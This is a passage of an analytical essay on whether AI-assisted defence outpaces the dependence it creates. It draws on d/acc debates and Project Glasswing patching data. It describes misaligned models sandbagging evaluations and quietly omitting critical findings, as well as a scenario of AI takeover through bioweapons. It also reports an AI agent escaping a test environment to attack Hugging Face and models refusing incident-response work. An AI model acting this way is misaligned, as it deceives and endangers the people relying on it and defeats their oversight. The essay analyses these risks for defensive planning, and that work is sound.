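# Whether AI assistance speeds societal adaptation faster than it deepens dependence

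## What adaptation, dependence and trust mean here

AI creates new dangers and is also one of the tools people use against them. Attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software, and defenders use it to find and fix the same weaknesses. Some researchers expect this help to let societies keep up with the harm AI does. Others think societies will come to depend on the help, lose the ability to manage without it, and then find they cannot trust it in the emergency where it matters most.

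Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced a small version of the problem in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little or no human direction) broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than the usual days. But the first models they tried refused the work, and the company did not yet know which model had powered the attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published eleven days later, identified that model as an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test environment. A team in that position has to choose between getting an answer in hours with AI and in days without it, before it knows which models it can trust.

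### Adaptation and resilience

The usual way to make AI safer is to change the AI, by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who gets access. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call these measures capability-modifying interventions and expect them to weaken over time, mainly because capable systems are getting cheaper to build. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can afford to build a capable system, some will release theirs without safeguards, and others will strip the safeguards from models whose parameters they can download.

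Adaptation covers the changes a society can make other than to the AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to their paper, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall from around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Safer cars were one reason, and speed limits, awareness campaigns and new attitudes to drink-driving were others.

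Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, a first harm follows, and then wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps. In one example that covers all three, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing (sending deceptive emails tailored to particular people) to get into an arms manufacturer's files and sell them to a foreign state.

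Avoidance means trying to stop the emails from being sent. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the courts can make the crime riskier to attempt. Defence means trying to make the emails fail once they are sent. The company trains its staff to recognise them, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy means limiting the harm once the thief has got in. The company can plant false documents among the real ones to mislead the buyer, and the government can give engineers less reason to work for the foreign state, which often needs their unwritten know-how to make sense of the papers.

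Hardly any of this needs AI. The warning software might use it, but the rule about a colleague's approval works just as well when every AI model is offline. Adapting to AI is different from using AI to adapt, and only the second can make a society dependent.

The reason to adapt with AI is speed. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle that a society has to keep repeating:

1. identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI introduces or worsens;
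2. identify possible responses and assess them;
3. put the suitable ones in place and measure whether they work.

Each turn of the cycle takes time. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can implement solutions. AI could in principle shorten any of the steps, by spotting a risk, drafting a response or checking the result. Bernardi and colleagues recommend, as one of nine measures, that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and give defenders access to them.

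Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out this cycle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for the ability of societal systems to absorb shocks, recover from them and adapt. In this sense, adaptation is one part of resilience, alongside measures that resist a shock beforehand, keep critical functions going while it lasts, and restore normal service afterwards. The broader sense suits a crisis better, because a hospital with a backup generator is resilient during an attack even if it learns nothing from it. Coping and adapting can also conflict, since, as the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points out, coping means preserving a system and adapting can mean replacing it. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures work against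 AI risks.

### Use and dependence

Dependence is how much worse and slower a task goes when the help disappears, compared with how it went before anyone adopted the help. Suppose a shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a calculator. If the battery dies, she does the sum on paper and gets home late. Her dependence is close to zero because she is as good on paper as she ever was.

Her dependence can grow in two ways. She may go ten years without adding a column by hand and find that she now makes mistakes. Or the shop may grow to forty branches, so that she adds as well as ever but can't finish the takings by hand before the next morning. People worry more about the first, but the second is easier to miss because nobody's skill has declined, so a test of individual ability wouldn't detect it.

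How often someone uses AI is therefore a poor measure of dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models affect their users' autonomy, does not count very long conversations, heavy use for technical work, or consulting AI about many areas of life as dependency if the person still functions independently and has other resources available. These criteria concern individuals, and partly their emotional lives, so an organisation needs its own test, though the same principle applies.

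Dependence also differs from believing AI too readily. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which deals with software engineers, treats dependence as a functional adjustment to a useful tool, not a fault in itself, and reserves "overreliance" for trust that exceeds what the system can do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as single failures of judgement that can lead, over time, to a lasting habit of substituting the machine's work for one's own. Either can occur without the other. A team that checks every line its AI produces may still be helpless when the service stops, while a newcomer who accepts a wrong answer on the first day is overreliant but not yet dependent.

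Dependence can itself become a hazard to a society. Bernardi and colleagues recommend defensive AI, but growing reliance on AI is also one of their three worked examples of danger. In that example, institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, people can no longer follow the decisions well enough to supervise them, and so the institutions bring in AI auditors as well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not count delegation as a loss of control as long as people keep effective decision rights, institutions able to revise the arrangement, and something to replace the AI with. An organisation can test whether it has a workable replacement by switching the AI off during a quiet period.

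### Misalignment

Developers train a large AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The training procedure rewards some of the model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more common. Any aims the model ends up with are products of this process. Bengio and colleagues name two ways it can go wrong. The reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted, or the model may learn a goal that fits its training examples but misapply it in new situations. For example, a security assistant rewarded each time an incident report closes may learn to fix incidents or to close reports, and for much of its training nobody could tell which.

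A misaligned model pursues aims its developer and users did not intend, possibly while appearing helpful. It need not be malicious or conscious. Misalignment makes testing harder because a model may perform below its real ability in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging, so a good test record is not conclusive evidence that the model is aligned.

How useful one model is as a check on another depends on how many deployed models are misaligned. If only some are, a sound model can check the work of an unsound one. The user may not know which is which, but a disagreement between them is at least a warning. If all are misaligned, a second model's agreement is worth little, since both may be wrong for the same reason, and the user has to rely on people and on checks that people or ordinary software can carry out.

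Buying from several companies does not guarantee the easier case. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) opened a debate on this point. It discusses AI 2027, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote in which misaligned AI systems take power from humanity. In the debate, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their models by similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo thinks it matters most *which* models are misaligned, because the world might tolerate misalignment in weaker models but not in the most powerful ones. Both are talking about superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability, but Demski's point applies just as well to a security team choosing between two products today.

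### Wrong, unavailable, or working against the user

The question "Can we trust it?" covers several worries that call for different precautions. The simplest is that the AI may be wrong. Models sometimes present false information as fact, which is called hallucination. Suppose a model labels 17,000 logged events and mislabels 2 per cent of them at random. An analyst who rereads 300 events, also picked at random, should find about six mistakes and will know that the work needs redoing.

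The AI may also be unavailable because a provider's filter blocks the request, the service goes down, or the developer withdraws the model. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* tells security teams not to assume that their incident-response tools will work on real attacker material. Users can easily notice this kind of failure, but checking doesn't help because the AI has produced no output to check. It helps to have another model, or people, ready beforehand.

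The AI may also be working against the user. Suppose the model mislabels only five of the 17,000 events, the five that show how the intruder can get back in. The same sample of 300 has less than a one in ten chance of including any of them, and the thousands of correct labels make the model look excellent. Harm done by what a model leaves out is called omission, and random checks are bad at catching it. The cause could be misalignment or tampering, where somebody secretly interferes with a model during its development, but the result for the analyst is the same. People who use these systems routinely see errors and refusals, but help that works against its user is hard even to count because the successful cases leave so little trace.

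### The two claims

People who are hopeful about AI assistance would say that it speeds up defenders as well as attackers. Bengio and colleagues observe that the capabilities that create risks can also strengthen defences, for instance by finding unknown software flaws early enough to patch them or speeding up research on medical countermeasures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shifting the balance between attack and defence towards safety, often through AI systems that specialise in defence. Bernardi and colleagues add that widely available models may lag behind the best ones, which could give defenders time to fix flaws before most attackers can exploit them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the AI 2027 scenario has the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly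 the same. He originated defensive acceleration, or d/acc, the proposal to speed up protective technologies more than harmful ones.

Demski objects that if the best AI systems are misaligned, the defensive technologies would have to come from those same systems, which could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo expects a failure that is harder to notice, in which AI works conspicuously on all sorts of protective projects except the few that would actually stop it.

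The opponents' second argument does not require a misaligned model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a ratchet in which AI-run operations set the pace and everybody needs more AI to keep up, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises the concern that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation, so aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

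Neither claim is likely to be true of every kind of help. Someone judging a particular kind can start with the response time, which is the time from the start of a problem to having a working remedy in place, measured with and without AI. If AI does not shorten it, speed alone does not justify much dependence. The next step is to measure dependence by taking the AI away from people who have grown used to it and timing them again, which gives the fallback time.

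The next step is to compare response times with and without AI against the time before damage becomes irreversible. Suppose a team needed three days to deal with an intrusion before it adopted AI, needs six hours with AI, and would now need five days if the AI failed. If the damage becomes irreversible after a week, the team has gained a great deal and risked little. If it becomes irreversible after four days, the team could once meet the deadline without AI but no longer can, so whether adopting AI was worthwhile depends on how often it will fail. The hardest question is how much of the six-hour response the team could still use if it learned, on the morning of the attack, that one of its models was misaligned and nobody could say which. The answer can overturn the earlier conclusions.

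## The case for AI-assisted defence and what it assumes

Much of the case for AI-assisted defence comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He proposed defensive acceleration in 2023 and restated it about a year later in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to build protective technologies without giving more power to central authorities, so the "d" in d/acc stands for "decentralised" as well as "defensive".

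He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists identify the virus's sequence, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. For one person with an immune condition, an AI assistant on her own device uses the testers' readings to recommend the safest restaurants. The outbreak is over in two months, although only about 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home.

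AI plays a small part in this argument. It might help design a filter, but the owner can then use the filter without AI. AI became central in July 2025, when Vitalik Buterin replied to AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes power.

### Why Buterin doubts the scenario's ending

In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI that controls the world releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin thinks defences would have improved by then too. He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast testing that gets infected people to isolate at once by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, as with measles, each would now infect fewer than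 one, and the outbreak would die out.

These figures are guesses, and they assume that the measures reach everybody. If each measure instead reached a random half of the places or people, cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the three measures together would cut it by a factor of about 3 instead of 18. The measles-like disease would still spread fast.

Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy soon. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, as it does in the scenario, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings. His argument also doesn't require a complete defence. A biological war waged by AI would still be extremely dangerous, but an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

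He is even more optimistic about software. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finding tool, the attacker will do a lot of damage at first. But if everyone has the tool, developers can run it before releasing their code, and they eventually find the bugs first. His evidence is a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that he had an AI model compile. This is thin support for such a large claim. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

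An AI could also talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin wants individuals to counter this with an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. The politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions could get one first.

All of this depends on three conditions that he states himself. Local authorities outside the hostile AI's control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate public debate so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

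### The reply from AI 2027's side

Kokotajlo accepts that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. In his 2028 scenario, the leading AI companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business. Amazing new technologies appear, as Buterin says they should, but almost all come from the same few misaligned systems. There is no second-strongest AI left to install the filters. Nobody has a loyal personal assistant either, because in that ending nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

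He also thinks surviving the first strike is a low bar. France might protect its power grid from superhuman hacking and still lose a war against robots and drones made in American and Chinese factories. He challenges Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicts it will run into trouble because nobody will be able to build tools for resisting persuasion until 2028, when the misaligned AI may already be working against whoever builds them.

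In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson is more hopeful that the company's staff would notice sabotage. They could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate fifty. If only the experts came up with a great idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would act on it. He says that if outside experts listed reforms to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI adopted none of their top ten, most people would not conclude that it was acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company has much more power over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo, who had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI, conceded that the situation would be different if the whole staff distrusted it.

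This part of the dispute is largely about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to compare the two lists. Even if they were, the comparison could only reveal omitted ideas that human experts can think of themselves.

Despite their disagreement, both sides think that defence has a better chance if superintelligence comes later, and both reject the idea that building a single dominant AI is the only option.

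### Four premises

The case for AI-assisted defence needs four things to be true:

1. AI makes defensive work faster.
2. Defenders get models comparable to the attackers' in time to use them.
3. Defenders can put into practice what the AI proposes.
4. The help is honest.

The first has the widest support, including from Bengio and colleagues. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, go further and identify applications that people should deliberately speed up. Some would help people anticipate problems and plan for them. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, gives the example of an AI assistant that helps decision-makers understand a fast-changing situation and so avoid a catastrophic mistake. Others would help groups cooperate, for instance through automated negotiation. A further set targets particular risks, and includes automating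 AI safety research. Dougherty (2025), in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, quotes the condition that this must happen early enough relative to the automation of research that makes AI more capable.

Given this condition, the first premise as people usually put it is incomplete. AI has to speed up defence more than attack, or by enough to make up for any advantage attackers already have. In biology that advantage is large. *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) explains why, drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, and can keep trying until someone stops them.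 Defenders, however, have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work mostly in the open.

An AI tool that helps attackers and defenders equally leaves defenders behind. Moulange puts protein design in this class because a researcher can use it about as easily to make a disease worse as to block one. He prefers tools that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory it came from, which deter attackers without giving them anything they can use.

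The writers disagree about the other premises. Buterin defends the second premise by arguing for open-weight models and a wide spread of technology, while Kokotajlo thinks it won't hold. Buterin mostly infers the third premise from how powerful AI is in the scenario, but Moulange sees it as the main problem.

Buterin's own work is least clear on the fourth premise, that the defenders' AI will not work against them. In *d/acc* he asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. An air filter meets that standard, but the personal AI he proposed six months later to guard against manipulation does not, since it protects its owner only if it is loyal. Moulange leaves the premise unstated. He writes about human attackers and does not discuss whether the defenders' own AI might be a threat.

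### Whether defenders get the models in time

The developer of a new capability can give defenders a head start by letting them use it before attackers can. Suppose a company lets hospitals and software makers use a new model today, and an open-weight model of similar ability appears in four months. The defenders have those four months to strengthen their defences before attackers have the same help. If getting permission to use the model takes three months, they have only one month left for the work itself.

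When Moulange wrote in October 2025, some people working on biological defence were losing their head start in this way. The academics he knew who used AI mostly lacked the more expensive subscriptions and had to wait months for models that reason through a problem before answering. Government computer systems were slow to change. Many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special defensive access from any major AI company, although Google DeepMind had a good programme for trusted academic researchers and OpenAI had promised something similar for vetted institutions. He wants governments and companies to give defenders access first. For these researchers the second premise was false at the time, but for reasons that an access programme could fix.

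The gap is harder to close between rival AI developers. Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by longer than that. Davidson replies that a six-month delay matters little when an AI takeover and building physical defences would both take years. His reply is convincing for attacks that need factories or armies, but weaker for hacking and persuasion, where an attacker has nothing physical to build.

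The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose that ability, on some measure, doubles every year and a rival is six months behind. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable, both now and in ten years. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same six-month gap makes the leader 64 times as capable. The length of the gap in months therefore isn't enough to tell whether users of the trailing models can still defend themselves.

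The objection to his 2023 proposal that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that defences might take half a century while superintelligence might arrive in six years. They argued that speeding up defensive technology would therefore not be enough, and that someone would also have to slow down dangerous technology. Buterin proposes two measures in response in *d/acc*. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give everyone with a vulnerable laboratory or data centre a reason to secure it.

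If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Large-scale AI hardware would contain a chip that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies, and all such hardware would stop without them. Consumer devices would be exempt.

This pause would also harm defenders, because the signatures authorise either every machine or none. A hospital or security team that relies on AI in a data centre would lose it along with everyone else. Defenders whose fallback time was still short would gain the most time from the pause. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects that, within about five years, a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

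### Whether defenders can use what AI gives them

Moulange thinks defensive acceleration may be the most important strategy against extreme AI risks, but he argues that its supporters stop too early, since "the tool isn't the defence." Researchers publish a model, announce that it will transform vaccine development, and move on. Often nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether they have heard of it. The developers may then need a month to get the software working.

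Moulange recommends that developers confirm defenders want a tool before building it, give them early versions to practise on, and then measure whether it helps. Researchers already run randomised trials to see how much AI helps students with laboratory biology, which bears on how much it might help an attacker. Moulange would like similar trials with expert defenders. Without them, a claim that AI speeds up defence may describe only the step that AI performs, rather than the whole time it takes to put a remedy in place.

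A working product can also fail to reach anyone. Moulange cites the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine and then more or less shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. Faster research would not have changed which vaccine the company preferred to sell.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would be catastrophic, raised a related doubt in the debate under Kokotajlo's post. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions some have developed while using chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? Its absence counts against assuming that defenders will build something merely because they could, though one missing product doesn't show that defence always lags.

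### Decentralisation as an answer to dependence

Buterin wants defence decentralised for two reasons. The first is political, because he thinks central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. The second concerns dependence. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the risks of relying too much on AI together with "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

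Dependence does the most harm when a single supplier can cut off the assistance. An open-weight model on the user's own hardware keeps running even if its developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or starts refusing certain requests. Buterin points to a Taiwanese app called Message Checker, which scans for suspicious content on the phone itself. He worries that governments will get lazy and all rely on Palantir, an American data-analysis company, for their security. If they combined locally developed and open-source technology instead, one supplier's failure would not leave every city unprotected at once.

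This answers only part of the objection. A team that runs its own model can lose its skills as quickly as a team that rents one. Its model is also likely to be weaker than the best available. Buterin accepts this when he describes a personal AI slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade its owner. If Demski is right about similar training, ten local models may also share the same fault.

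Decentralisation also conflicts with the head start. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. Yonathan Arbel, another participant in the debate, noted that people already strip the safeguards from published models. A developer could give vetted defenders early access and publish the model later, which would preserve some of both benefits. But during those first months, when the help is most valuable, the defenders would depend entirely on the developer.

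Someone must also pay for defensive technology. In *d/acc*, Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control undermines many of the usual ways of making money, and that private companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines. He wants new forms of public funding for open projects. Moulange would rather see more start-ups, because customers pay only for things that help them.

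Buterin would rather protect potential victims than pursue attackers, which he describes as armouring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves. Protective measures such as air filters limit dependence on AI, because people can test them and keep using them even if the AI that designed them turns out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo also prefers protection where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. Such threats need constant monitoring, and if AI does the monitoring, people will depend on it for as long as the threat lasts.

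## How much time AI saves in finding and fixing software flaws

Moulange worried that people who say AI speeds up defence may be timing only the step the AI performs. Software security is a good place to check this, because the work divides into clear stages and AI companies have published counts for several of them. Someone has to find a flaw, work out its cause, write a fix (a patch) and test it. The response time ends only when the patch is installed on every machine that runs the faulty code.

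### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a team needs five days to find a flaw, three to diagnose it, four to write the fix, four to test it and four to install it everywhere, for a total of 20 days. An AI model that makes finding, diagnosing and writing ten times faster cuts those steps from 12 days to 1.2. Testing and installing still take eight days, so the whole repair takes 9.2 days and is only about 2.2 times as fast as before.

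Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, f is 12/20, or 0.6, and k is 10, so S = 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.17.

Even if finding and diagnosing the flaw and writing the fix took no time, eight days of testing and installing would remain, so S could never exceed 2.5. A model that was a hundred times faster at its stages instead of ten would save this team only about one more day, while halving the testing time would save two.

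The formula also assumes that AI does not change how long the other stages take. If the AI writes fixes that nobody on the team fully understands, testing might take eight days instead of four. The repair would then take 13.2 days and the speed-up would fall to 1.5.

### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

A real team has many flaws to deal with at once, so finding them faster can make the typical repair slower if the team can't also install fixes faster. Suppose a team used to find 10 flaws a month and could install up to 20 fixes a month, so nothing had to wait. With AI it finds 100 a month but can still install only 20 fixes, so the backlog grows by 80 a month. After six months, 480 flaws are waiting. If the team fixes them in the order it found them, a flaw found that day will wait two years.

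The backlog is less alarming than it sounds, because the flaws were in the software before anyone found them. The team can also fix the 20 worst of the 100 flaws it finds each month, which is better than fixing whichever 10 happened to turn up. The backlog does harm if the team can't tell which flaws are the worst, or if attackers learn about the ones not yet fixed.

According to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, about 1.4 per cent. At that rate, attackers would use only one or two of the 100 flaws the team finds each month.

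But the team has to guess which flaws those are, and VulnCheck can only count attacks that somebody noticed. Ranking flaws by severity also helps less than it used to. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks warns that attackers can use AI agents to combine several minor flaws into a major attack. Organisations usually fix minor flaws last.

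### Project Glasswing

The best public record of such a backlog comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, in which organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure important software (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had already used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

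Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic published counts for several stages of this work, so readers can see where it slowed down. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a security mailing list post that reproduces the company's totals. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, as Anthropic (2026) last updated it.

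| Total so far | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches from maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the total number of reports rose by about 650 a month and the total number of patches by about 100. The number of unpatched reports therefore grew from about 1,500 to about 4,450, which is the imaginary team's problem on a larger scale.

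Not every one of those reports describes a real flaw that still needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Anthropic may also miss some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But the November total leaves out duplicate reports, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and maintainers had to read those too.

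The work stalled in two places. The first was human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. Six outside security firms reproduce the possible flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376, about one in six of the possible flaws Claude had found, and confirmed 6,009 as real.

The figures in the May update give companies reason to keep the review rather than trust the model's own ranking. Reviewers had by then examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but rated only 1,094 that highly. More than a third of the model's urgent warnings were therefore false or less urgent than rated, and a team that can fix only 20 flaws a month has little time for those.

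The second bottleneck was patching. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this probably understates the delay because it leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch.

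The response time for a flaw runs until users install the patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and notes that this doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it. The dashboard therefore has no figure for installation.

Organisations that control every stage of finding and fixing flaws moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Business customers using Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster because these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. These are a seller's figures for its own product, but the explanation is plausible. The time a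 model saves can vary greatly depending on who has to act after a flaw is found.

### What the critics make of the numbers

The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the May figures looked wrong. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release the details. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

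*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, was harsher in November. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. Claude produced 11,813 new findings over the same period. Garrity's total is much lower than the 629 patches on the dashboard. The ledger covers only 7,349 findings, and Anthropic withholds the details of each until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the gap. On either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

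Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. The ledger listed 1,670 findings as duplicates in November, up from two in September. Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the increase shows that Claude found fewer distinct flaws than it seemed to. It doesn't support Garrity's inference that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting.

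Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic. He regards this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the others before attackers could use them.

To address the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

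The outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never fix it. curl is also only one project. But its maintainers still had to read 19 reports that led to no fix, so the scanner shifted checking from paid reviewers to people who were already short of time.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits that supplies engineers along with OpenAI's models. The engineers check the findings before maintainers see them and then help to write the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week, dozens of engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million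 fund for open-source security, which it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### More code, but few more releases

Ordinary software development also shows a gap between activity and output. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Another study (He et al., 2026) also found that output rose far less than activity.

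Such a gap could arise because AI speeds up only part of the work, which limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and releases came out 1.3 times as fast, coding would have taken up a little over a third of the original time. The rest would have gone to tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. This is only an illustration, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and more activity does not necessarily mean faster work. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing. In either case, measuring AI's benefit by the amount of code would overestimate it several times over.

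### The outages of November 2026

By autumn, the surge in discovered flaws had created more work for the people who install patches. The Business Times reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security company Qualys. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Microsoft's October update had fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Every customer that uses the affected products has to test and install these fixes. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) cited a report that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed.

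Then several important American systems failed within six days. The dates and explanations below come from Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*, Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*.

| Began | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | An undetected software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
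| 13 November | Air traffic communications of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router overloaded an ageing network |
| 13 November | Workday, a personnel and payroll service | A test of the backup site went wrong |
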